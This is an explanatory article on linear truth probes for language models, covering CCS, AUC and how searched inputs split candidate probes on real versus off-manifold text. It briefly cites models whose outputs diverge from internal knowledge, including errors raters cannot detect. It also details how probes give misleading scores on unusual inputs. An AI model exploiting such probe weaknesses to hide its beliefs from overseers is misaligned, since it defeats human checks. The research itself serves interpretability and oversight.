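# Truth probes and searched inputs: telling real disagreements from off-manifold artifacts

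## Truth probes and the search for inputs that split them

A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates, from the numbers inside a language model, whether a statement the model has just processed is true. Such probes are of interest because a model's output may differ from what it has worked out internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect this: a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to earn good ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. A probe bypasses the output, but several probes can fit all the available data about equally well and still measure different things. One remedy is to search for inputs on which these probes give opposite answers and have a person decide which answer is right. Whether that works depends on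 what kind of input the search finds.

### Activations, linear probes and AUC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token position. The activation has 1,024 entries in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and 4,096 in GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. Later layers work from these numbers, so the activations must encode whatever the model has computed about a statement by that point. Researchers usually probe the activation at the statement's last token.

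A linear probe consists of a weight for every entry of the activation, written together as the vector w, and one constant b. Its score for an activation h is

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". With a toy activation of two numbers, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is "true". The weight vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. A sigmoid function can convert the score to a probability between 0 and 1. The formula returns a score for every vector of the right length, including vectors that no sentence has ever produced, and the score alone can't be used to identify those vectors.

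Researchers usually fit w and b to the activations of statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this in *The Geometry of Truth* with curated sets of simple true and false statements, and noted that this line of work was controversial because some probes had failed to generalise in basic ways.

A common measure of a probe's quality is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b has no effect, but reversing the sign of every score turns 0.75 into 0.25.

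### A probe trained without labels

On questions that people cannot answer, nobody can supply the labels that this recipe needs. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without them, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They take yes-no questions and write each one out with both answers: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the training never uses the information which. They compute an activation for each version and subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the groups. Then they choose w and b to minimise a loss, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions:

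loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises it. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested a sixth model but left it out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so for each test set they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. This choice uses a little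 information from the labels, and it means that even an untrained probe can beat 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Fabien Roger, 2023) reports 75% accuracy for random, untrained probes on some of the easier datasets.

### How many truth-like features are there?

The CCS loss does not single out truth, although the method depends on the idea that truth has a structure few other things in a model share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the optimum by tracking any yes-no property of questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that contains the letter k, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every question that doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The theorem shows that such a probe exists,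 but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. Which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

Collin Burns's own argument, which he presented as tentative, was more about models than about the loss. He expected a very capable future model to represent only a few truth-like features, which behave consistently under negation as truth does. Such a model would find it useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true. On an arbitrary question, it would rarely be useful to represent whether a particular celebrity would agree, unless the prompt mentioned that person. If there are only a few such features, one can list them by finding one with low loss, searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continuing. If truth is among them, the remaining task is to identify which one it is. Picking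 one of 2ᵏ candidates takes k bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-no question. Burns guessed that 1 to 3 bits would remain (two to eight candidates), and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different. To separate the model's belief from "what a human would say", he suggested using questions too hard for any person, where the human feature should be near 50/50 and the model's belief should be confident.

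Farquhar and colleagues disagreed about how many features are as consistent under negation as truth is. They pointed out that features for what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe help predict internet text, and that each of these would be just as consistent. Roger made an estimate by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly. Sums of these probes also tend to be good probes, so he concluded that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits.

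Burns replied that Roger had counted directions, when what mattered was the number of functionally different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many planes fit between them, and probes that sort every statement the same way are for practical purposes one probe. The reply is fair, because Roger measured accuracy, and two probes that are each 91% accurate may disagree on none of the test questions or on as many as 18% of them. But it leaves open how many functionally different features there are. Two probes are functionally different only if they give opposite answers on some input, so settling the dispute requires searching for such inputs.

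### What label-free methods find instead of truth

There is good evidence that probes trained without labels can learn to track something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues added a line to each of a set of movie reviews, stating at random that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Probes on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, then predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. Adding a random "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of the prompt had a similar effect, although CCS tracked the added word only from some random starting points.

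In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a test that used no planted features. They ran probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 8B using LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. All the methods recovered political leaning when the prompt asked for it, but when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the outputs of nearly all of them still matched the political labels better. This held even for a probe trained on true and false labels for easier statements (comparisons of numbers). The only exceptions were ensembles that summed the scores of many probes built from the directions in which the activations vary most.

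In a second experiment, on school maths problems, they did plant features. Adding a line that reported a professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. This fits the explanation that these methods pick up whatever is most salient to the model. Combining many probes helped only partly, as did mixing the label-free loss with labels from easier questions. They also warn that in real use, where nobody has the correct answers, such a failure can go unnoticed until it does damage.

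Even with a better loss, a label-free method also can't pick out a concept that isn't the salient one in the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues set up a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether a label-free method could judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. Picking out such a concept takes information from elsewhere, and the obvious source is a small number of labels that people can vouch for.

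### Why look for splits

Suppose a researcher has two candidate probes and can obtain only a few trusted labels. If both probes answer "true" on a statement, the label will show that both were right or both were wrong, so it can't favour either one. Only a split, an input on which the probes give opposite answers, can do that, though how much evidence a given split provides is a separate question.

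Candidate probes agree by construction on nearly all the available data. If two of them disagree on one ordinary statement in 500, a person labelling at random would have to label about 500 statements to find one that distinguishes the probes. Researchers therefore search for inputs on which the probes disagree. They can run both probes over a large body of text and keep the disagreements, or change an input's tokens step by step to push the two scores apart. For linear probes, the gap between the scores grows along the difference direction, which is the weight vector of one probe minus that of the other.

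This example and its numbers are invented. Probes A and B are trained on the same thousand simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Cats are reptiles". Probe A tracks what is true, and probe B tracks what most people would say. The two are the same for these statements, and both probes have an AUC of 0.97. The researcher does not know which probe is which.

Probe A gives −2.1 and probe B gives +1.8 for "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon", which is false but widely believed. Probe A gives −3.4 and probe B gives +4.6 for a string of unrelated tokens, "harbour ;; 47 vel the the %% lattice".

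The Great Wall sentence is a real split because the disagreement follows from the difference between the concepts the two probes track. A trusted label of "false" is evidence for A and against B. The token string is an artifact split, meaning a split on an input where at least one probe's score carries no information about the concept it normally tracks. The string states nothing, so it has no correct label, and most people would have no view of it. An annotator in a hurry might still mark it "false" because it is nonsense, which would wrongly count as evidence for A. The gap between the scores is 8.0 on the string and 3.9 on the sentence, so a search that ranks inputs by the size of the gap returns the string first.

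A split is an artifact when a probe's score isn't linked to the concept it is meant to measure, and odd-looking text is only the most common sign of this. The Great Wall sentence with two words misspelled would very likely still give a real split, while a fluent sentence can have no truth value. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat a given right. All the methods that used no labels, or labels only for easier questions, scored the value judgements about as confidently as the maths. If probe A splits from another probe on such a value judgement, its score doesn't measure truth. It is also not obvious how a probe's training should treat these sentences. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a question of stability, and measures how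 far a linear truth probe's boundary moves when the labels change for statements that are neither true nor false.

### Three kinds of activation

Researchers call the activations from ordinary text "natural activations" and often call the region they fill the "activation manifold". The activations from the Great Wall sentence lie in this region, as do those from the thousand statements used to build probes A and B.

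Some activations come only from strange text, such as a string of unrelated tokens. Anyone can produce them by giving the model that text, but no ordinary document would produce them.

Other activations don't come from any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, but a vector of 4,096 entries stored at 16 bits each can take up to about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ values. Almost none of the possible vectors therefore come from a short text. In practice, vectors that no text produces arise when someone edits an activation directly, for instance by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to it.

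An activation can be off-manifold because only strange text produces it or because no text does. A search that changes tokens can end at a strange string, but an annotator can still read that string. A search that changes the activation vector directly can end at a point that no text produces. The annotator then has nothing to read, so no label can exist, however large the gap between the probes.

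The natural region has no sharp edge, because what counts as ordinary depends on the body of text used for comparison. A page of source code is ordinary input for a model trained on the internet. But probes A and B were fitted to one-line statements about capitals and cats, so their training data included no activations like those from a page of code, and their scores on it may mean as little as their scores on the token string.

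## Why probes that agree on ordinary text can be driven apart

Natural activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Two linear probes can weight a low-variation direction differently and still give the same answers on ordinary text. An input whose activation moves far along that direction will get different scores from the two probes. A short calculation shows how unusual such an input has to be.

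### The gap between two scores

Probe A has weights w_A and a constant b_A, and probe B has w_B and b_B. Both read the same activation h, so the gap between their scores is

gap = (w_A·h + b_A) − (w_B·h + b_B) = d·h + constant

where d = w_A − w_B is the difference direction. If the activation moves by a vector m, the gap changes by d·m. A move at right angles to d changes both scores by the same amount and leaves the gap as it was.

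How much ordinary text moves the gap depends on the covariance matrix of natural activations, written Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation, and the other cells show how far pairs of entries rise and fall together. Over ordinary text the gap has a variance of dᵀΣd, so its standard deviation is

s = √(dᵀΣd)

If the entries vary independently, s² = d₁²σ₁² + d₂²σ₂² + …, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th entry. An entry that hardly varies adds very little to s, even if the two probes give it very different weights.

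### How far an input has to move

Suppose a search has to widen the gap by an amount c. The plain length of the move is a poor measure of how unusual the result is, because a move of length 1 may be routine in one direction and unheard of in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring a move in standard deviations of the data:

D(m) = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. With independent entries, this means dividing each component of the move by the standard deviation of its entry, then squaring, adding up and taking the root. In a toy activation whose two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a move of 1 along the first entry has distance 1. The same move along the second has distance 10.

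The smallest move that does the job follows from one inequality. The change in the gap, d·m, equals the dot product of Σ^½d and Σ^−½m, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Those lengths are s and D(m). So c ≤ s × D(m), and therefore

D(m) ≥ c/s

The move m = cΣd/s² reaches this bound exactly, so the smallest distance is c/s.

Setting c = 2 gives a clear split, with one probe at +1 and the other at −1. In the toy activation, d = (1, 0) gives s = 1, so the search must move 2 along the first entry, which is 2 standard deviations. With d = (0, 2), s = 0.2, and the search must move only 1 along the second entry, but that is 10 standard deviations. If the gap follows a Gaussian distribution, about one ordinary sentence in 44 lies at least 2 standard deviations above the average, compared with about one in 10²³ for 10 standard deviations. Ordinary text can therefore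 produce the first split, but only unusual input can produce the second, even though the second move is half as long. A score based on the activation's total distance from the average can miss the second move, because thousands of other directions add to the same total.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The bound c/s holds for any data with an invertible covariance matrix. The Gaussian assumption is needed only to convert distances into frequencies, but it matters a great deal there. Without it, we can be certain only that at most one ordinary sentence in 100 lies 10 or more standard deviations from the average. Real activations may have heavier tails than a Gaussian. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how truth probes carry over from one kind of truth to another, included heavy-tailed data in its simulations, such as Student's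 t with three degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, roughly one sentence in 4,800 would lie at least 10 standard deviations above the average, so a large body of text would contain many of them.

Activations also form clusters. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, plotted the last-layer activations of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B for seven sets of questions. Most sets formed their own clusters, with biology and maths clearly apart, and the difference between right and wrong answers was less prominent. The plotting method, t-SNE, tends to exaggerate separation, but some clustering by topic is to be expected.

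When activations form clusters, a single average and covariance matrix can make an unusual point look typical. Suppose the values along some direction fall into two equal-sized groups centred on −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5. A point at 0 therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of zero along this direction, although it lies ten within-group standard deviations from either centre and no ordinary text lands there. A researcher can estimate Σ separately for each kind of text, but this leaves fewer samples for each matrix. If the activation vectors have 4,096 entries, Σ has over eight million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,096 samples has no inverse.

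A large c/s is therefore a good sign that a split needs unusual input, unless the tails are heavy. A small c/s is weaker evidence that ordinary text can cause the split, since an activation can be close to the average and still be one that no ordinary text produces.

### Boundary tilting

The idea that a classifier can have large weights in directions where the data vary little comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued against the common view that a linear classifier with many input dimensions must have adversarial examples. They made two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained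 on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half. Changing an image just enough to flip the classifier's answer with equal confidence turned a black right half white, or a white one black, so the altered image belonged to the other class.

In their own explanation, what matters is the angle of the boundary, the set of points where the score is zero. Suppose someone rotates a classifier's weight vector towards a direction z along which the data hardly vary. On the data, the scores shrink by a common factor but nearly all keep their sign, so accuracy barely changes. The boundary now runs close to the data, however, and a short move along z crosses it. For Gaussian data, Tanay and Griffin worked out the share of points that change class:

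share = (1/π) × [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the classifier's tilts towards z before and after the rotation, and r is the standard deviation along z divided by the standard deviation along the classifier's starting direction. If r = 0.001, rotating the classifier from 9° to 81° changes the class of only about 0.2% of the points.

The classifiers before and after the rotation behave like a pair of candidate probes. Multiplying all of a probe's numbers by the same positive factor does not change its answers, so we can scale both probes to have a weight of 1 on the direction that varies. Their weights on z are then tan 9° ≈ 0.16 and tan 81° ≈ 6.31. The difference between the probes therefore lies entirely along z, with a weight of about 6.2, and s is about 0.006. Widening the gap by 2 takes a move of more than 300 standard deviations along z, but the length of that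 move is only about 0.3, a third of one standard deviation along the direction that varies.

Tanay and Griffin also showed when training produces such a tilt. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven strengths of L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages was about 4° at the strongest setting and about 83° at the weakest. Error on new images was lowest at an intermediate setting, so in that experiment extreme tilt coincided with overfitting.

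A classifier can be accurate and still be strongly tilted. Rescaling the pixels to equal variance before training, or whitening them (which also removes the correlations), slightly improved test error, to 1.2% and 1.5% respectively, but increased the tilt to about 86° and 90°. The L2 penalty then treats every rescaled entry alike, even though a weight of 0.1 on an entry whose original standard deviation was 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of 10 on the original entry. Researchers commonly rescale activations to equal variance when training probes, which removes much of the protection that L2 regularisation would otherwise give.

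Researchers have since applied the idea to deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, in which a network also learns from altered inputs, removes the tilt along low-variance directions.

### Weights that the training data never change

The training data does not vary at all along some directions. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers never tilted along these directions, because doing so cannot improve the fit. Whether a truth probe has nonzero weight along them depends on its initial weights.

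Consider logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. For an activation h with a label y of +1 (true) or −1 (false), the loss is log(1 + e^(−y × score)). Let p be the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Gradient descent then changes the weights at each step by

w ← w + η·y·(1 − p)·h

averaged over the training examples, where η is the step size. Each update is a multiple of a training activation. If w starts at zero, it can therefore only ever be a sum of multiples of training activations, which mathematicians call their span.

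With 500 training statements and 4,096 entries, the span has at most 500 dimensions. The remaining dimensions, at least 3,596 of them, are at right angles to every training activation and make up the null space. If w starts at random values, it has some component v in the null space. No update changes v, and because v·h = 0 for every training activation, v has no effect on the training scores or the training loss. Two probes with different random starts therefore carry different null-space components into d, and neither can be detected from the training data.

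An L2 penalty of strength λ gradually removes v, because each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and the data gradients don't restore v. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so 37% of v is left after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Weak regularisation or a short training run can therefore leave much of v intact. This argument covers plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so they can move the weights outside the span even from a zero start.

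*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a related result for small neural networks. When all the training data lie in a subspace, the parts of the first-layer weights at right angles to it keep their initial random values. Under certain conditions on the network's size, a small change to an input at right angles to the subspace then flips the network's classification, and the same change works for many inputs. The change can be smaller when the data leave more dimensions unused. Smaller initial weights or a sufficiently strong L2 penalty make the network more robust. The theorems are directly relevant to probes that are small neural networks, but they do not cover linear probes.

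### Different training data, different weights

Two probes that start from zero and have the same regularisation can still differ if they were trained on different examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 samples, all from the same source and the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The probes predicted whether the model's reply to an online comment was toxic, so they were not truth probes. The average cosine similarity between pairs of weight vectors was 0.25, an angle of about 76°, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The pairs ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

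Differences between the training samples explain the disagreement better than different local minima, which Wehner and Fritz give as part of the cause. A direction that appears only in one probe's 500 samples can get weight only in that probe. The loss for logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single minimum, so training runs can't settle in different ones.

To see what a cosine of 0.25 means for a search, suppose the ten weight vectors have equal length and each is the sum of a part common to all ten and a part specific to its own sample. Suppose also that the specific parts are perpendicular to the common part and to each other. The common part then makes up a quarter of each vector's squared length. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the common part, so d contains only the parts specific to the two samples.

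The cosine does not show whether ordinary text varies along those peculiar parts. Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between truth probes from different domains was close to zero for most pairs, including a pair where the probe from one domain had an AUC of 0.99 on the other. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 8,192 entries per activation, and put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 100 in one place and below 200 in another. The thousands of remaining dimensions dominate the plain cosine. They therefore used a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

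weighted cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The correlation between two probes' scores on the same data predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would carry over to another domain (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine between the probes' directions). Azizian and colleagues had taken low plain cosines, mostly below 0.5, as evidence that truth has a different direction for each task. Part of that dissimilarity may be noise from directions along which the data hardly vary, although many of their probes did fail on other tasks.

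The weighted cosine also gives s, the standard deviation of the gap between the two probes' scores. If each probe's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and their correlation is ρ, then s² = 18 × (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.98, s is 0.6, so widening the gap by 2 takes a shift of 3.3 standard deviations. At 0.999, s is 0.13 and the same change takes 15 standard deviations. The better two candidate probes agree on ordinary text, the more unusual an input must be to split them by a given amount.

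Conversely, probes can track different things even when the angle between them is smaller. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two probes, one fitted only on examples where the true answer matches a prescribed answer and the other fitted on mixed examples. They were about 57° apart, closer than the toxicity probes, but one had an AUC near 1 and the other near 0.

### Why a search for large gaps finds these directions

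The smallest move a search could find is c/s. A search that only maximises the gap won't necessarily find it, because the gap grows fastest along d, regardless of the variance in that direction.

In the earlier toy activation, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, setting d = (1, 1) makes s about 1.005. An ordinary move of about 2 along the first entry would widen the gap by about 2. A search that follows d instead moves by 1 along each entry, which also widens the gap by 2. The plain distance is shorter, but the move along the second entry is 10 standard deviations. The search has gone off-manifold even though ordinary text could have produced the same gap.

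The same thing happens in the null space, on a larger scale. Suppose two probes have random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training leaves those weights unchanged in 3,596 unused dimensions. If an input's activation has a component of length 10 in those dimensions, in a direction unrelated to d, it typically changes the gap by about 0.14. Lining that component up with d changes the gap by about 8.5, sixty times as much. A gradient search finds this direction at once, while random sampling would almost never find it. The search can exploit the direction even if the language model doesn't use it, and a model may not use the directions that probes read. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that removing the directions their probes read from a puzzle-solving network had no greater effect than removing random ones.

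A search that changes tokens can't set the activation freely, so it will usually get only part of this gain. But it still ranks strings by the gap, and among all possible strings, those that move the activation furthest along a neglected direction rank highest. Reading through existing text is more limited. If s = 0.2 and the gap is roughly Gaussian, the largest gap in a million ordinary sentences will be only about 1 above the average.

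D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrated this effect for predictors in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind, as can happen with several candidate probes. In one analysis, they built pairs of predictors that had the same error and differed only in a set of random numbers drawn before training. They then shifted all the test inputs by one small vector chosen to hurt the first predictor. Its error rose up to threefold, while the second predictor's error hardly changed. This difference came from the random numbers, so it isn't evidence that the second predictor had learned the task better.

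### Little variation in the training data

Ignoring every direction in which the training data hardly vary would discard real disagreements as well as artifacts. In the Great Wall example, probe A tracks truth and probe B tracks common belief, and the two coincide on all thousand training statements. Those statements hardly vary along the direction that separates truth from common belief, so on the training data a real difference between the concepts looks just like one left over from random initialization.

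Ordinary text does vary along that direction, because it contains many false but widely believed claims. The Σ in the formula should therefore come from a broad sample of ordinary text, not from the probes' training set. Dropping all of the broad sample's low-variance directions could also remove the ones that separate true statements from false ones. In the activations that Ying and colleagues examined, true and false statements were mixed together along the highest-variance directions and separated only along lower-variance ones.

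A small c/s on broad text doesn't make a disagreement real either. On ordinary text unlike the training statements, such as a page of source code, the probes may disagree only because of weights left over from random initialization. D'Amour and colleagues found that equally good linear predictors can diverge on ordinary data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All the models did about equally well on British patients, but their accuracy varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. Accuracy on the British patients only weakly predicted accuracy on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135).

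## What truth probes read when text stops looking ordinary

The distance c/s measures how unusual an input must be for two linear probes' scores to differ by a given amount, but not what either score means on that input. A probe fitted to ordinary statements may still separate true from false when the text is strange, or it may measure something else, possibly unrelated to what the text states. Researchers have tested this by altering statements with known truth values.

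### Altering statements without changing the facts

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, MMLU has exam questions on dozens of subjects, OpenBookQA has science questions that often need some reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. For the three question sets, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, so the task was to tell right answers from wrong ones.

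They altered this text in five ways. They added one to five random character errors, inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, and used the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character, as in "In France, the city of Paris is". They also translated the text into French and Spanish, and negated it. Only negation reverses the truth value.

They then measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones. The first two, a linear probe and a small neural network with three hidden layers, read the activation at the final token. The third, P(True), prompts the model with six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

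To put the alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity stands in here for how unlike the model's training data a text is. OLMo's training data are public, so Haller and colleagues could check this directly. Versions of True-False with higher perplexity contained sequences of six tokens that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

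### How far the AUC falls

On the original True-False statements, the linear probe, the neural network and P(True) all had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to each method's results across all the versions, and the slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). Their appendix swaps the first two figures, but the difference between them is well within the standard errors (0.07 and 0.08), so the two probes are about equally sensitive to perplexity.

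The published slopes are labelled standardised, but they can't be in the usual sense. With a single predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation between the two variables, so it can't be steeper than −1, yet some of these reach −5.30. The slopes are therefore useful for ranking models and datasets, but they don't show how much AUC falls for a given rise in perplexity.

For Llama 3.1 8B with the neural-network probe, the fall was steepest on MMLU (slope −1.76), followed by OpenBookQA (−0.77), with TruthfulQA and True-False both at about −0.45. Long questions may explain part of the steep fall on MMLU. Three of the eleven MMLU subjects in the main analysis were high-school history subjects, whose questions are several times as long as most others. In a separate analysis by subject, all three had slopes of −1.8 or steeper. The original OLMo 7B, however, fell most steeply on True-False.

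The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest slope for both kinds of probe on MMLU, while the two Gemma models had nearly flat slopes on most datasets. A flat slope can mean that a probe is robust, or only that its AUC started near 0.5 and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

Gaps in the model's knowledge do not explain the losses. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the AUC was higher, but it fell at about the same rate as on the full set (slopes of −0.67 and −0.53).

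For typos, stray punctuation and Yoda word order, AUC on True-False fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC more than the other alterations did. Negation didn't change perplexity or the AUC of the two activation probes, although P(True) got worse. A search constrained by perplexity would therefore let translated statements through, even though the probes separate true from false less well on them.

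### Lost information and moved information

Haller and colleagues fitted new probes to each altered version of the statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. Testing the original probes on altered text would have been simpler but couldn't have shown why a probe failed.

A toy activation shows the problem. Suppose that true and false statements form two groups along the first entry, and that the scores in each group follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. If the averages of the groups are δ standard deviations apart, then

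AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x. With δ = 4, a probe that reads the first entry has an AUC of 0.998. An alteration might move the whole difference to the second entry. The old probe would drop to 0.5, but a new probe would return to 0.998, so the information would still be there. Alternatively, the alteration might shrink the difference to 0.5 standard deviations. Then even the best probe would reach only 0.64. In both cases the old probe does badly, but only in the second would a refitted probe do badly too.

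Haller and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss lies in the model's representation. The neural network's result supports this conclusion, because the network could have found a curved boundary between true and false statements if one had replaced the straight one. But the evidence covers only one layer and one token position. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, which may take more layers to process. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the best layer depends on the kind of statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth of simple facts became readable in the early to middle layers, but the correctness of sums became readable only much later.

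These AUCs also limit how well we can expect candidate probes to do. A probe fitted to ordinary statements will usually do no better on misspelled statements than a probe fitted to misspelled ones. If the probe fitted to misspelled statements has an AUC of 0.7, a disagreement on such text between two probes fitted to ordinary statements is weak evidence at best.

### Why optimised gibberish is a different case

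Every altered statement in this experiment is true or false. The same test can't be run on strings of unrelated tokens, because they have no truth values from which to calculate an AUC.

The trend makes it plausible that probes read nothing from gibberish, but their scores on it can still be large. An AUC near 0.5 means only that the scores of true and false statements overlap. Haller and colleagues also altered their statements without regard to probe scores, whereas a search picks the strings on which the scores are furthest apart. The token string in the Great Wall example had scores of −3.4 and +4.6, and a researcher who expected scores near zero on gibberish would take both for confident answers.

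Strange text doesn't always destroy the truth signal. Poulis and colleagues put the words "Green table running bright." before each statement and added "Answer:" after it. Probes refitted to activations from this text could still distinguish true statements from false ones, and they carried over to other tasks much as probes fitted without the extra words did. The statement was intact, so the model could still process it. A search may also produce a readable statement surrounded by nonsense tokens, and that string can have a correct label.

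### Negation turns a probe around

Truth probes can be consistently wrong even on fluent text. Poulis and colleagues fitted linear probes to affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning that nearly every false statement scored above nearly every true one. Probes fitted the same way in the middle layers handled both kinds well.

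To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used a decomposition that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. It has one direction for truth in general and another whose meaning reverses under negation. If T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and P is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, a probe's score is roughly

score = T × (g + P × q)

where g and q show how strongly the probe reads the general direction and the reversing one. On affirmative statements the score is T × (g + q), so any mixture with the same sum fits the training data equally well. On negated statements it is T × (g − q), which has the wrong sign whenever q is larger than g.

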